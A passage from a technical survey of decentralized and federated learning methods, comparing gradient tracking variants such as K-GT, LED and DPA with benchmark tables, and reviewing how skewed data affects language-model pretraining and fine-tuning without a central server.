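Two later methods have guarantees only for training with a central server and strongly convex losses. *GradSkip* (Maranjyan, Safaryan and Richtárik, 2022) lets clients with easier losses stop computing gradients early. A client whose own loss has condition number κ_i computes at most min(κ_i, √κ_max) gradients per round on average, where κ_max is the largest condition number of any client. If κ_max is 10,000, a client with κ_i = 10 computes at most 10 gradients per round on average, while the client with the largest condition number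 may compute 100. The bound on the number of rounds stays the same. *Communication Efficient Federated Learning with Linear Convergence on Heterogeneous Data* (Liu and Wang, 2025) introduces FedCET, which halves the traffic of SCAFFOLD because clients and server exchange only one model-sized vector. FedCET converges exponentially to the exact minimum, but its search for a safe learning rate starts below 1/(2HL), where H is the number of local steps and L is the smoothness constant, so the learning rate must shrink as the number of local steps grows.

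### Skipping exchanges in gradient tracking

The obvious approach on a graph is to run ordinary gradient tracking but skip most of the exchanges, which Liu and colleagues call periodical gradient tracking. Between exchanges, each agent adds the change in its own gradient to its estimate z_i. The estimate therefore equals the agent's current gradient plus a correction that stays fixed until the next exchange, much as in SCAFFOLD.

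A weakness is that the agents compute the next correction from only the batch gradient of the last local step. The correction therefore contains the full noise of one batch, and the agent applies it H times in a row. Independent errors of size σ in H gradient steps add up to about ησ√H, but the same error repeated H times adds up to ησH. For H = 20, that is 20ησ instead of about 4.5ησ. If the agent averaged its 20 gradients before computing the correction, the repeated error would also add up to about 4.5ησ.

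Skipping exchanges is riskier in exact diffusion, the one-message method also known as D². Alghunaim (2023) reports in *Local Exact-Diffusion for Decentralized Optimization and Learning* that the method often diverges in simulations when exchanges are skipped. The update equations show why. After an exchange, the agent adds the whole shift it received from averaging to its correction. That shift makes up for H steps of drift, but the agent applies the correction at every step, so it overcorrects by a factor of about H. With exact averaging and small steps, an error e in the correction becomes (1 − H)e after one round, so it grows in magnitude for any H above 2.

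### K-GT

Liu and colleagues solve the noise problem with K-GT, in which agents track the sum of their local updates. (K is their symbol for H.) In each round, agent i does the following:

1. It takes H steps along g_i + c_i, with local step size η_c and a fixed correction c_i.
2. It divides its total movement by Hη_c to get z_i, its average corrected gradient over the round.
3. It exchanges its model and z_i with its neighbours.
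4. It replaces c_i with c_i − z_i + Σ_j w_ij z_j.
5. It averages models with its neighbours, after scaling everyone's movement by a second step size η_s.

In matrix form, step 4 is C ← C + Z(W − I). If an agent has moved in a different direction from its neighbourhood, the new correction cancels part of the difference in the next round. Writing out z_i shows that this rule uses the mean of the H batch gradients, whereas periodical tracking uses only the last one. With H = 1, K-GT is ordinary gradient tracking.

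For non-convex losses on any connected graph, the squared global gradient, averaged over training, falls to ε within a number of exchanges proportional to

σ²/(nHε²) + σ/(p²√H·ε^(3/2)) + 1/(p²ε).

For periodical tracking, the middle term has no √H. The leading term is σ²/(nHε²), so H local steps eventually reduce the number of exchanges by a factor of H. The last term does not contain H, so the theorem does not guarantee any savings when gradients are exact. The theorem also requires a local step size of at most about p/(HL), so the agents cannot move further by taking more steps.

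Removing ζ from the bound requires one round of exact averaging at the start, as in one-step gradient tracking. Here, the averaging sets each correction c_i to the network's average gradient minus the agent's own. Liu and colleagues instead start all corrections at zero in their experiments and find that this works well.

It is more important that the corrections sum to zero, because step 4 never changes their sum. At the optimum in the two-agent example, they are −3 and 3. If agent 1 restarts and loses its correction, their mean becomes 1.5, and the agents then settle where the average gradient is −1.5, at x = 2.25 instead of 3. An agent that has lost its correction therefore cannot resume from zero unless all agents reset together.

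### Experiments with K-GT

Liu and colleagues first tested K-GT on least-squares problems with 10 agents on a ring and noisy gradients. K-GT needed about 2,000 exchanges to reach a given target with one local step per exchange, but only about 100 with 20 local steps, so the number of exchanges fell in proportion to the number of local steps. Its final error did not depend on how much the agents' data differed, whereas DSGD's error grew with both these differences and the number of local steps. Periodical tracking also avoided the drift on these problems, so its disadvantage is noise rather than bias.

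They then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, with 5 or 10 agents on a ring. In the skewed setting, each agent held images of only one or two of the ten digits. The agents communicated once per pass over the whole dataset, taking 94 local steps between exchanges with 5 agents and 47 with 10. K-GT was the most accurate method on the skewed data, and its lead was larger with 10 agents, but no method was as accurate as it had been on randomly divided data. The paper shows these results only as curves.

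Gradient tracking with batches H times larger did about as well as K-GT for the same number of exchanges and gradient computations. The experiments show that K-GT tolerates many local steps, but not that local steps help more than larger batches.

### One vector instead of two

Alghunaim's Local Exact-Diffusion (LED) sends one vector per link and round, compared with two for K-GT. Each agent takes H steps using its gradient and a correction βy_i, then averages the resulting model with those of its neighbours. It updates y_i by adding the difference between its model before and after averaging. The factor β avoids the overcorrection that makes naive skipping diverge. With β = 1/H, the agent spreads this difference over the H steps of the next round.

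With exact averaging, this choice of β makes LED identical to K-GT with η_s = 1, and to SCAFFOLD with mean gradients and all clients taking part. On sparse graphs, LED and K-GT differ. The table shows how much of the remaining error each eventually removes per exchange in the two-agent example, with exact gradients and a local step size of 0.1.

| Averaging | Method | H = 1 | H = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
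| Exact | Either | 20% | 65% |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | LED | 20% | 13% |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | K-GT | 11% | 2% |

Ten local steps speed up training considerably with exact averaging but slow it down with weak mixing, because the agents move far in each round on corrections that improve only slowly. Reducing the local step size to 0.01 brings K-GT back to about 12% at H = 10, which is hardly better than a single step of 0.1. More steps are not always better even with exact averaging. At H = 20 and η = 0.1, the agents remove only 32% per exchange.

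### When local steps pay

Wu and colleagues give a general account of this pattern. They analyse periodical tracking with exact gradients and assume that the global loss is strongly convex, though the local losses need not be. The number of exchanges then scales as

L/(μH) + (δ + μ)/(μ(1 − |λ|)) + |λ|(δ + L)/(μ(1 − |λ|)²),

times a logarithm of the target accuracy. Only the first term shrinks with H. Extra local steps stop helping much once their number exceeds about

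L(1 − |λ|)²/(|λ|(L − μ) + δ + μ).

On a complete graph, this is L/(δ + μ), which equals 100 if L = 1,000μ and δ = 9μ. On a ring of 16 agents, it is below 0.003 for any data, so by this rule the agents should communicate after every step. The formula is only a rough guide because it omits constants and comes from upper bounds.

Simulations with 20 agents fit the rule. In a logistic regression, local steps did not help on a random graph with |λ| = 0.97, but they greatly reduced the number of exchanges at 0.59 and on the complete graph. On real data, too many local steps also increased computation. With 50 agents on a well-connected graph (|λ| = 0.11), up to 20 extra local steps hardly increased the total number of gradients computed when every agent had the same mix of two classes. When each agent had only one class, this limit fell to about 10 extra steps.

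The same paper also reports an experiment with a deeper network on MNIST, in which each of 10 agents held five randomly chosen digits. To reach the same accuracy, tracking needed about 800 exchanges with one extra local step and 60 with 20 extra steps. K-GT, LED and Scaffnew were similarly robust, while uncorrected DSGD converged more slowly as H grew. The graph was well connected, with |λ| = 0.18, so these results may not carry over to a ring.

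Corrections may be unnecessary if one model fits every agent's data, since uncorrected local steps then also reach the exact solution, as described earlier. In linear regression where this holds, tracking makes Wu and colleagues' bound on the number of exchanges depend linearly instead of quadratically on δ/μ, but it adds the term with (1 − |λ|)² and doubles the communication in every exchange. Tracking should therefore be worthwhile when the curvatures differ greatly and the graph is dense. In their simulations with similar data, tracking did no better than uncorrected steps, and did worse on poorly connected graphs.

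### Less noise and faster mixing

Later work on general graphs tries to weaken the dependence on noise or on the graph. In *Distributed Stochastic Momentum Tracking with Local Updates*, Huang and Pu (2025) combine local steps with momentum tracking and an accelerated form of gossip that needs no extra rounds. They compare the resulting method, LMT, with earlier methods for non-convex losses. In the table, s is 1 − |λ|. All four bounds also contain the term σ²/(nHε²).

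| Method | Drift | Noise that depends on the graph | Noise-free term | Graph factor in the noise-free term, ring of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSGD with local steps | ζ/(sε^(3/2)) | σ/(√(Hs)·ε^(3/2)) | 1/(sε) | 20 |
| K-GT | – | σ/(s²√H·ε^(3/2)) | 1/(s²ε) | 390 |
| LED | – | σ/(√(Hs)·ε^(3/2)) | 1/(sε) | 20 |
| LMT | – | σ/(s^(1/4)√H·ε^(3/2)) | 1/(√s·ε) | 4 |

LED's bound is that of DSGD with the drift term removed, while K-GT's correction makes its bound depend much more strongly on the graph. LMT reaches the lowest possible order of exchanges once H is about √s·σ²/ε. It requires a mixing matrix without negative eigenvalues, so on the ring each agent must give its own model more weight, which raises the factor of 4 to about 6. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.001, the required H is then about 160.

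*Pareto-optimal Trade-offs Between Communication and Computation with Flexible Gradient Tracking* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents FlexGT, which can alternate several local steps with several rounds of gossip. During the local steps, each agent computes its gradients at the model it held when the round began. This prevents drift within the round, but makes the local steps resemble one step on a large batch. An accelerated version comes close to the lowest possible number of exchanges, provided the agents know how well connected their graph is.

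DSE-MVR (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Decentralized Local Updates with Dual-Slow Estimation*) tracks the accumulated local update and reduces its noise with momentum-based variance reduction, which compares gradients of the old and the new model on the same batch. The leading terms of the method's bound do not depend on the noise if the batches are large or the agents take many local steps.

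### Memory, participation and step counts

SCAFFOLD, K-GT and LED all require each agent to store a correction as large as its model between rounds. A hospital's server can easily do that, but a stored correction is useless to a phone that joins training once and never returns. SCAFFOLD allows clients to skip rounds, but this introduces the factor N/S into its bounds, and the clients' corrections become outdated while they are absent. The theorem for K-GT assumes a fixed graph on which every agent takes part in every exchange.

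It also assumes that all agents take exactly H steps, so the fastest must wait for the slowest. In K-GT, unequal numbers of steps need not change the final model, because every agent's corrected gradient is zero at that model. But an agent that takes 20 steps and divides its movement by 10 gets a z_i twice as large as it should be, which can make the corrections overshoot. Dividing by the actual number of steps avoids this error, but the convergence theorem does not cover that version. GradSkip allows unequal amounts of work but needs a server.

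## How the methods compare in shared tests and in larger models

The accuracies in the previous sections come from papers that used different networks, training schedules and tests, so comparing them rarely shows which method is best. The closest thing to a common test is the benchmark that Ghaderyan and Werner published in 2026 with their own method, DPA. They ran seven methods on the same data partitions, with 16 agents connected in a ring. They trained LeNet-5 on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing in ten classes), a slimmed-down VGG-11 and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100.

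Each agent tested its own model on the full test set after every pass over the data. The tables give the mean accuracy over all agents, the last five passes and three random seeds. "Update tracking" means GUT combined with quasi-global momentum, and DPA-1G is DPA with one exchange per round.

| Method, α = 0.1 | LeNet-5 on Fashion-MNIST | VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 |
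| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSGD | 85.97% | 65.97% | 57.49% | 26.19% |
| Gradient tracking | 84.52% | 76.12% | 70.25% | 42.15% |
| Quasi-global momentum | 89.68% | 75.43% | 81.79% | 44.64% |
| Momentum tracking | 90.05% | 82.44% | 79.79% | 49.54% |
| Update tracking | 89.67% | 80.89% | 85.17% | 45.34% |
| DPA-1G | 89.30% | 83.60% | 86.08% | 53.92% |
| DPA | 90.13% | 83.46% | 86.65% | 54.08% |

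| Method, α = 0.01 | LeNet-5 on Fashion-MNIST | VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSGD | 74.31% | 40.72% | 30.26% | 16.14% |
| Gradient tracking | 84.10% | 70.64% | 58.29% | 34.40% |
| Quasi-global momentum | 76.98% | 63.12% | 60.27% | 33.14% |
| Momentum tracking | 83.38% | 65.26% | 48.22% | 31.09% |
| Update tracking | 76.51% | 75.71% | 65.88% | 35.77% |
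| DPA-1G | 85.53% | 75.67% | 78.50% | 48.75% |
| DPA | 83.15% | 76.84% | 81.95% | 51.86% |

One of the two versions of DPA has the highest mean in every column. Its lead over the best older method is 16 points with ResNet-20 at α = 0.01, but at most 1.5 points in five of the other six columns. These smaller leads are often less than the spread between seeds.

### Rankings that depend on the task

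The older methods do not rank consistently. At α = 0.01, gradient tracking beats quasi-global momentum by 7.5 points with VGG-11 but trails it by 2 points with ResNet-20 on the same images. At α = 0.1, gradient tracking trails by 11.5 points with ResNet-20.

Momentum tracking does better than gradient tracking on all four tasks at α = 0.1 but worse on all four at α = 0.01, where the data are more skewed. Takezawa and colleagues found the opposite with eight agents: momentum tracking did best under the strongest skew. The step size may explain the difference. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, both methods used a learning rate of 0.1, but momentum tracking's momentum factor of 0.9 makes its effective step ten times larger.

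The benchmark also reverses an older result. Lin and colleagues found gradient tracking 8 points behind DSGD on the same kind of ring, with ResNet-20 and α = 0.1, whereas Ghaderyan and Werner find it 13 points ahead. The two groups roughly agree on quasi-global momentum (82.20% and 81.79%) and differ by 4 points on gradient tracking. They differ most on DSGD, for which Lin and colleagues reported 74.55% after tuning the learning rate and Ghaderyan and Werner report 57.49%, although both tested local models. The newer DSGD baseline therefore looks weak, and gains measured against it are probably too large.

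### Tuning and schedules

Ghaderyan and Werner tuned DPA themselves, but took the settings for DSGD, quasi-global momentum and update tracking from the public code of Aketi and colleagues. DPA also has more settings to tune: two momentum factors, and start and end values and a separate schedule length for each of its two averaging coefficients. Ghaderyan and Werner chose different momentum factors for different networks and graphs.

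The learning-rate schedules differ too. The older methods divide the rate by ten halfway through training and again at the three-quarter point. DPA raises it gradually over the first quarter of training at α = 0.1, or the first half at α = 0.01, and then keeps it constant. Ghaderyan and Werner tried a gradual start with the older methods and saw no improvement, but the comparison is still between whole training recipes, not just update rules.

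In a control run with evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, DPA reached 89.72% accuracy and update tracking 88.14%, so about 1.6 points of DPA's lead over update tracking have nothing to do with skew. Between even data and α = 0.01, accuracy fell by 7.8 points for DPA, 22.3 for update tracking and 27.7 for quasi-global momentum. Better general training can hardly explain why DPA lost so much less than the other two.

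### A better graph shrinks the differences

Ghaderyan and Werner trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 32 agents and α = 0.01. They compared the ring with two better-connected graphs. Each agent has three neighbours in the Dyck graph and four in their torus.

| Method | Ring | Dyck graph | Torus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-global momentum | 55.15% | 71.50% | 84.77% |
| Update tracking | 60.26% | 84.73% | 85.94% |
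| DPA-1G | 76.34% | 83.55% | 85.33% |
| DPA | 76.13% | 84.82% | 86.40% |

DPA leads update tracking by about 16 points on the ring but by less than half a point on the other two graphs. Quasi-global momentum is almost 30 points more accurate on the torus than on the ring. An agent using it on the torus sends four models per round, as many as an agent using DPA on the ring, and ends up 8.6 points more accurate. Where agents can form extra links, quasi-global momentum with those links seems to be the better use of the traffic.

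The mixing rate p does not fully predict these results. With equal weights, p is about 0.025 for the ring, 0.23 for this torus and 0.35 for the Dyck graph, yet quasi-global momentum does much worse on the Dyck graph than on the torus. This is possibly because a neighbourhood pools the data of five agents in the torus but only four in the Dyck graph, which matters when most agents hold little more than one class.

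DPA does not always win on the ring either. With VGG-11, 32 agents and α = 0.1, update tracking reached 83.56% and DPA 81.75%.

The benchmark does not include several methods from earlier sections, including cross-gradients, D², K-GT and RelaySGD. Vogels and colleagues reported 89.2% for RelaySGD with momentum at α = 0.01, far above any result in the VGG-11 column. But they used a different version of VGG-11 and a different training recipe, so their result should not be ranked against the benchmark's.

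### The same amount of communication

DPA, gradient tracking and momentum tracking send two model-sized vectors to each neighbour per round, and the other methods send one. To equalise communication, Ghaderyan and Werner trained the one-vector methods for 400 passes over the data and the two-vector methods for 200. Each agent then sent about 85 GB on CIFAR-10 and 87 GB on CIFAR-100. The table shows accuracy at fractions of that budget for ResNet-20 on the ring of 16 at α = 0.01. "Best older method" means whichever had the highest mean at that point.

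| Task and method | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, best older method | 46.61% | 56.00% | 73.47% | 78.39% | 74.52% |
| CIFAR-10, DPA-1G | 67.22% | 77.40% | 78.72% | 78.58% | 79.73% |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 61.99% | 73.46% | 80.08% | 81.30% | 82.00% |
| CIFAR-100, best older method | 23.36% | 29.76% | 37.82% | 39.97% | 35.94% |
| CIFAR-100, DPA-1G | 34.66% | 46.82% | 49.53% | 50.51% | 51.38% |
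| CIFAR-100, DPA | 37.99% | 45.57% | 48.60% | 50.89% | 51.97% |

At the full budget, DPA leads by 7.48 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.03 on CIFAR-100. The older methods in the table all send one vector, so DPA achieved this lead with half as many gradient computations as they used in these runs.

But the size of the lead depends on when training stops. On CIFAR-10, update tracking, the best older method throughout, loses almost 4 points in the last fifth of training. At 80% of the budget, DPA is only 2.91 points ahead of it, and DPA-1G is practically level with it. On CIFAR-100, the lead at 80% is still 10.9 points. The late drop on CIFAR-10 comes after the last cut in the learning rate, which would fit local overfitting, although nobody has tested that explanation here.

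Running time depends on more than the amount of data sent. In a simulation on four graphics processors, 200 passes took 47 minutes with quasi-global momentum, 54 with DPA and 116 with the original code for update tracking. These times come from one seed and include no real network delays.

### What is left after a final averaging

These accuracies are all for local models. After training, Aketi and colleagues' code also runs 51 rounds of gossip without gradient steps and tests the models again. Ghaderyan and Werner report the results of this second test in an appendix rather than in their main tables. The next table shows accuracy before and after this gossip for ResNet-20 on the ring of 16 at α = 0.01, after 200 passes. The "before" figures are from the last pass alone, so they differ slightly from those above.

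| Method | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSGD | 29.8% | 48.6% | 16.1% | 31.5% |
| Gradient tracking | 58.4% | 61.4% | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| Quasi-global momentum | 61.5% | 74.4% | 33.6% | 48.5% |
| Momentum tracking | 48.2% | 43.2% | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| Update tracking | 66.5% | 77.8% | 35.5% | 48.0% |
| DPA-1G | 78.6% | – | 48.8% | – |
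| DPA | 82.0% | – | 52.0% | – |

DPA's lead shrinks from about 16 points to 4.2 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on CIFAR-100. DPA-1G is less than a point ahead of the best older method on either task. At α = 0.1 on CIFAR-100, momentum tracking slightly outperforms DPA, with 54.24% against 54.12%.

Adding 51 averaging rounds to the 19,600 training rounds increases the communication of a one-vector method by about 0.26%. With equal weights on this ring, the extra rounds remove at least 99.5% of the squared disagreement between local models. Much of the older methods' apparent failure at α = 0.01 is in their local models and is reduced by averaging, as earlier results on merging would suggest. The exception is momentum tracking on CIFAR-10, where averaging lowered accuracy by 5 points.

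The original paper on update tracking supports this. For merged models in this setting, Aketi and colleagues reported 81.04% for update tracking with quasi-global momentum, only a point below DPA.

DPA's clearest advantage is that each agent has a good model without a merge, which matters if agents use their models while training continues. If they can wait and average their models at the end, the advantage is modest. The hardest test for DPA would be against the older methods with both corrections, 400 passes and a final averaging. Ghaderyan and Werner do not report this comparison.

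### Language models with a global average

All of the benchmark's networks classify small images, and the largest has far fewer parameters than a modern language model. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether skewed data cause similar losses in language models. Most of the evidence on that question comes from systems that average over all sites and so avoid the slow mixing of a sparse graph.

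Douillard, Feng and colleagues ran the best-known test in *DiLoCo* (2023). In their method, each worker takes 500 steps on its own text with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The workers then average the changes in their models, and an outer optimiser with Nesterov momentum applies that average to the shared model. Douillard, Feng and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on C4, a collection of English web text. To create skew, they clustered the text by its features in a pretrained model and gave each worker one cluster.

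The table gives perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word).

| Division of the text | 4 workers | 8 workers | 16 workers | 64 workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 15.23 | 15.08 | 15.02 | 14.95 |
| One cluster per worker | 15.18 | 15.02 | 14.91 | 14.96 |

Clustering slowed training early on and made the workers' updates point in less similar directions, but it did no measurable harm to the final averaged model.

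Several features of the test make this less surprising. The workers start every round from the same model. Before the first round, that model had already trained for 24,000 of the 88,000 steps, though leaving out this phase raised perplexity by only about 0.1. Clusters of English web text also share most of their grammar and common words, so no worker's data has a gap as large as that of an agent that has never seen a truck. The outer optimiser matters too, since performance was poor when Douillard and colleagues replaced it with plain averaging, as in FedAvg.

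They also dropped half of the workers' updates at random. A worker whose update was lost continued from its own parameters for another 500 steps. With clustered text, this raised perplexity by only 2.1%. This is their closest test of imperfect averaging, but a worker here returns to the shared model at its next successful exchange, which workers on a ring never do.

A more severe kind of skew did coincide with clearly worse results. In *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) gave each of five workers a different European language. The workers ran at different speeds and sent updates to a central synchroniser without waiting for one another. Their method, HeLoCo, compares each part of a late update with the outer momentum and weakens whatever points the opposite way. Its final loss was 7.35 with similar data on every worker and 7.91 with one language each. With ordinary Nesterov momentum,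 the losses were 7.89 and 8.29.

A rise of 0.56 in the loss multiplies perplexity by 1.75. Drift may have contributed, but so may the workers' unequal speeds, because each worker held one language and the model hardly trained on the slow workers' languages. The fastest worker, which held the English text, supplied 58% of all updates, while the two slowest together supplied 12%. The model was also tiny, at 15 million parameters, and a loss above 7 is poor (guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives 10.8), so the result is weak evidence about well-trained models.

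### Pretraining by gossip

There is less evidence for sparse graphs. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) replace DiLoCo's global average with exchanges between each worker and one or two random peers. With 30 local steps per exchange, their method came close to DiLoCo. But all workers draw from the same data distribution, and the convergence theorem assumes this too. They study differences in the workers' bandwidth and speed.

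This is a reasonable choice for a company that owns all the data, since it can shuffle the text before training. Skew matters when participants cannot pool their text. *DEPT* (2024) describes two further problems in that case, neither of which better averaging would solve. Because nobody can inspect all the sources, the participants cannot build a vocabulary that suits the whole mixture or control how often the model sees each source.

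No published study seems to have measured how much skewed text harms language models pretrained by gossip on a sparse graph. DiLoCo's result does not provide this measurement, because the drift term in the theory multiplies data differences by 1/p, and DiLoCo averages exactly. Such a study may appear soon, since work on gossip-based pretraining continues with methods such as *SPICE* (2026).

### Fine-tuning with a server

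Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has useful features, so an agent has less to lose by never seeing some classes. Several studies with a central server do find only small losses:

- *FedSODA* (2025) fine-tunes three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on data from 10 clients. It reports only a slight drop in performance as a Dirichlet partition becomes more skewed.
- *When Fine-Tuning LLMs Meets Data Privacy* (2024) tests models that repair faulty programs. The overall effect of skew was negligible, and skewed data often gave better results than even data. One 15-billion-parameter model, WizardCoder, did best with even data throughout.

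Other papers find that skew reduces accuracy. *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Data-Driven Heterogeneous Model Architectures* (2024) reports that plain federated training lost significant accuracy as skew grew on SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy stayed stable on Dolly-15K, a set of instructions and answers. The paper attributes this to Dolly having only eight types of task, which resemble each other. SNLI is a three-label classification task, much closer to the image experiments, so it makes sense that label skew reduces accuracy more there.

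*FLEx* (2025) tests an extreme case in which each client has instructions from only one subject area: general, financial or medical. Federated averaging did no better than training each client alone. However, the comparison favours isolated training if each client's model was tested on that client's own subject.

### Fine-tuning on a graph

*Decentralized Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Alizadeh and Pedarsani, 2025) compares fine-tuning without a server on even and skewed data. It uses LoRA, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a model with 7 billion parameters, agents exchange only 1 to 4 million numbers.

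Ghiasvand and colleagues tested skew on RoBERTa-base, a much smaller language model, with three clients. For tasks with two labels, one label made up 15%, 85% and 50% of the clients' data. Averaged over three sizes of the correction, skew lowered accuracy by 0.54 to 0.86 points on four tasks. These small losses are only partly reassuring, because the skew was milder than in common image tests. Two examples from the same client share a label 75% of the time on the most skewed clients, against 50% with balanced data. In CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, the figure is 55% or 92%, depending on how the experimenter defines α, against 10% with balanced data. A ring of three clients also links every client to every other, so it would not have been sparse. They also tested the averaged model, which hides local overfitting.

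The LLaMA-2-7B experiment used a real ring of 10 clients. Accuracy was 0.2 to 2.7 points below centralised LoRA on five tasks and 2 points above it on the sixth. The paper describes no skew in that experiment, so it measures how the communication graph and the local steps affect accuracy.

LoRA adds another difficulty because agents average its two factors, B and A, separately. Suppose B and A are single numbers, both 1 for one agent and both −1 for another. Each agent's correction, BA, is 1, but B and A both average to 0, so the combined correction is 0. The average is exact if the agents share the same A and train only B. *Stabilizing Decentralized Federated Fine-Tuning via Topology-Aware Alternating LoRA* (2026) therefore alternates between training B and training A. It reports clear gains on moderately and weakly connected graphs, but only competitive results on strongly connected ones.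 This suggests that poor mixing also matters for language models, at least when they use LoRA.

*DECA* tests the largest models trained on skewed data without a server, and it trains all the weights of their main layers. Eight clients were connected in a random graph and held data split at α = 0.25. The table gives the mean accuracy over four classification tasks. The first three rows differ only in what goes into Adam's running averages.

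| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local gradients only | 73.09% | 76.30% |
| Changes in the averaged model only | 65.19% | 81.29% |
| Both (DECA) | 79.32% | 82.30% |
| LoRA with gossip | 75.52% | 80.42% |
| Adapters with gossip | 76.37% | 23.28% |

The method in the second row is the closest to quasi-global momentum. It gained 5 points on the larger model but lost 8 on the smaller one, where the training loss oscillated, so quasi-global momentum's steady gains on images do not necessarily carry over to these models. Combining both sources of information worked best on both models. The adapters, small trainable layers inside a frozen model, scored close to random guessing with Llama on two of the tasks, which looks more like a failed training run than an effect of skew.

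These differences show that the choice of method matters on skewed data, but not how much the skew itself lowers accuracy, because the comparison includes no run with evenly distributed data. There seems to be no published test on models with billions of parameters that compares strongly skewed with shuffled data on the same sparse graph. The best hint comes from DistilBERT, a much smaller model. When Vogels and colleagues fine-tuned it at α = 0.1, gossip on a ring ended almost 6 points below RelaySum, so at least that much of the ring's error was avoidable.
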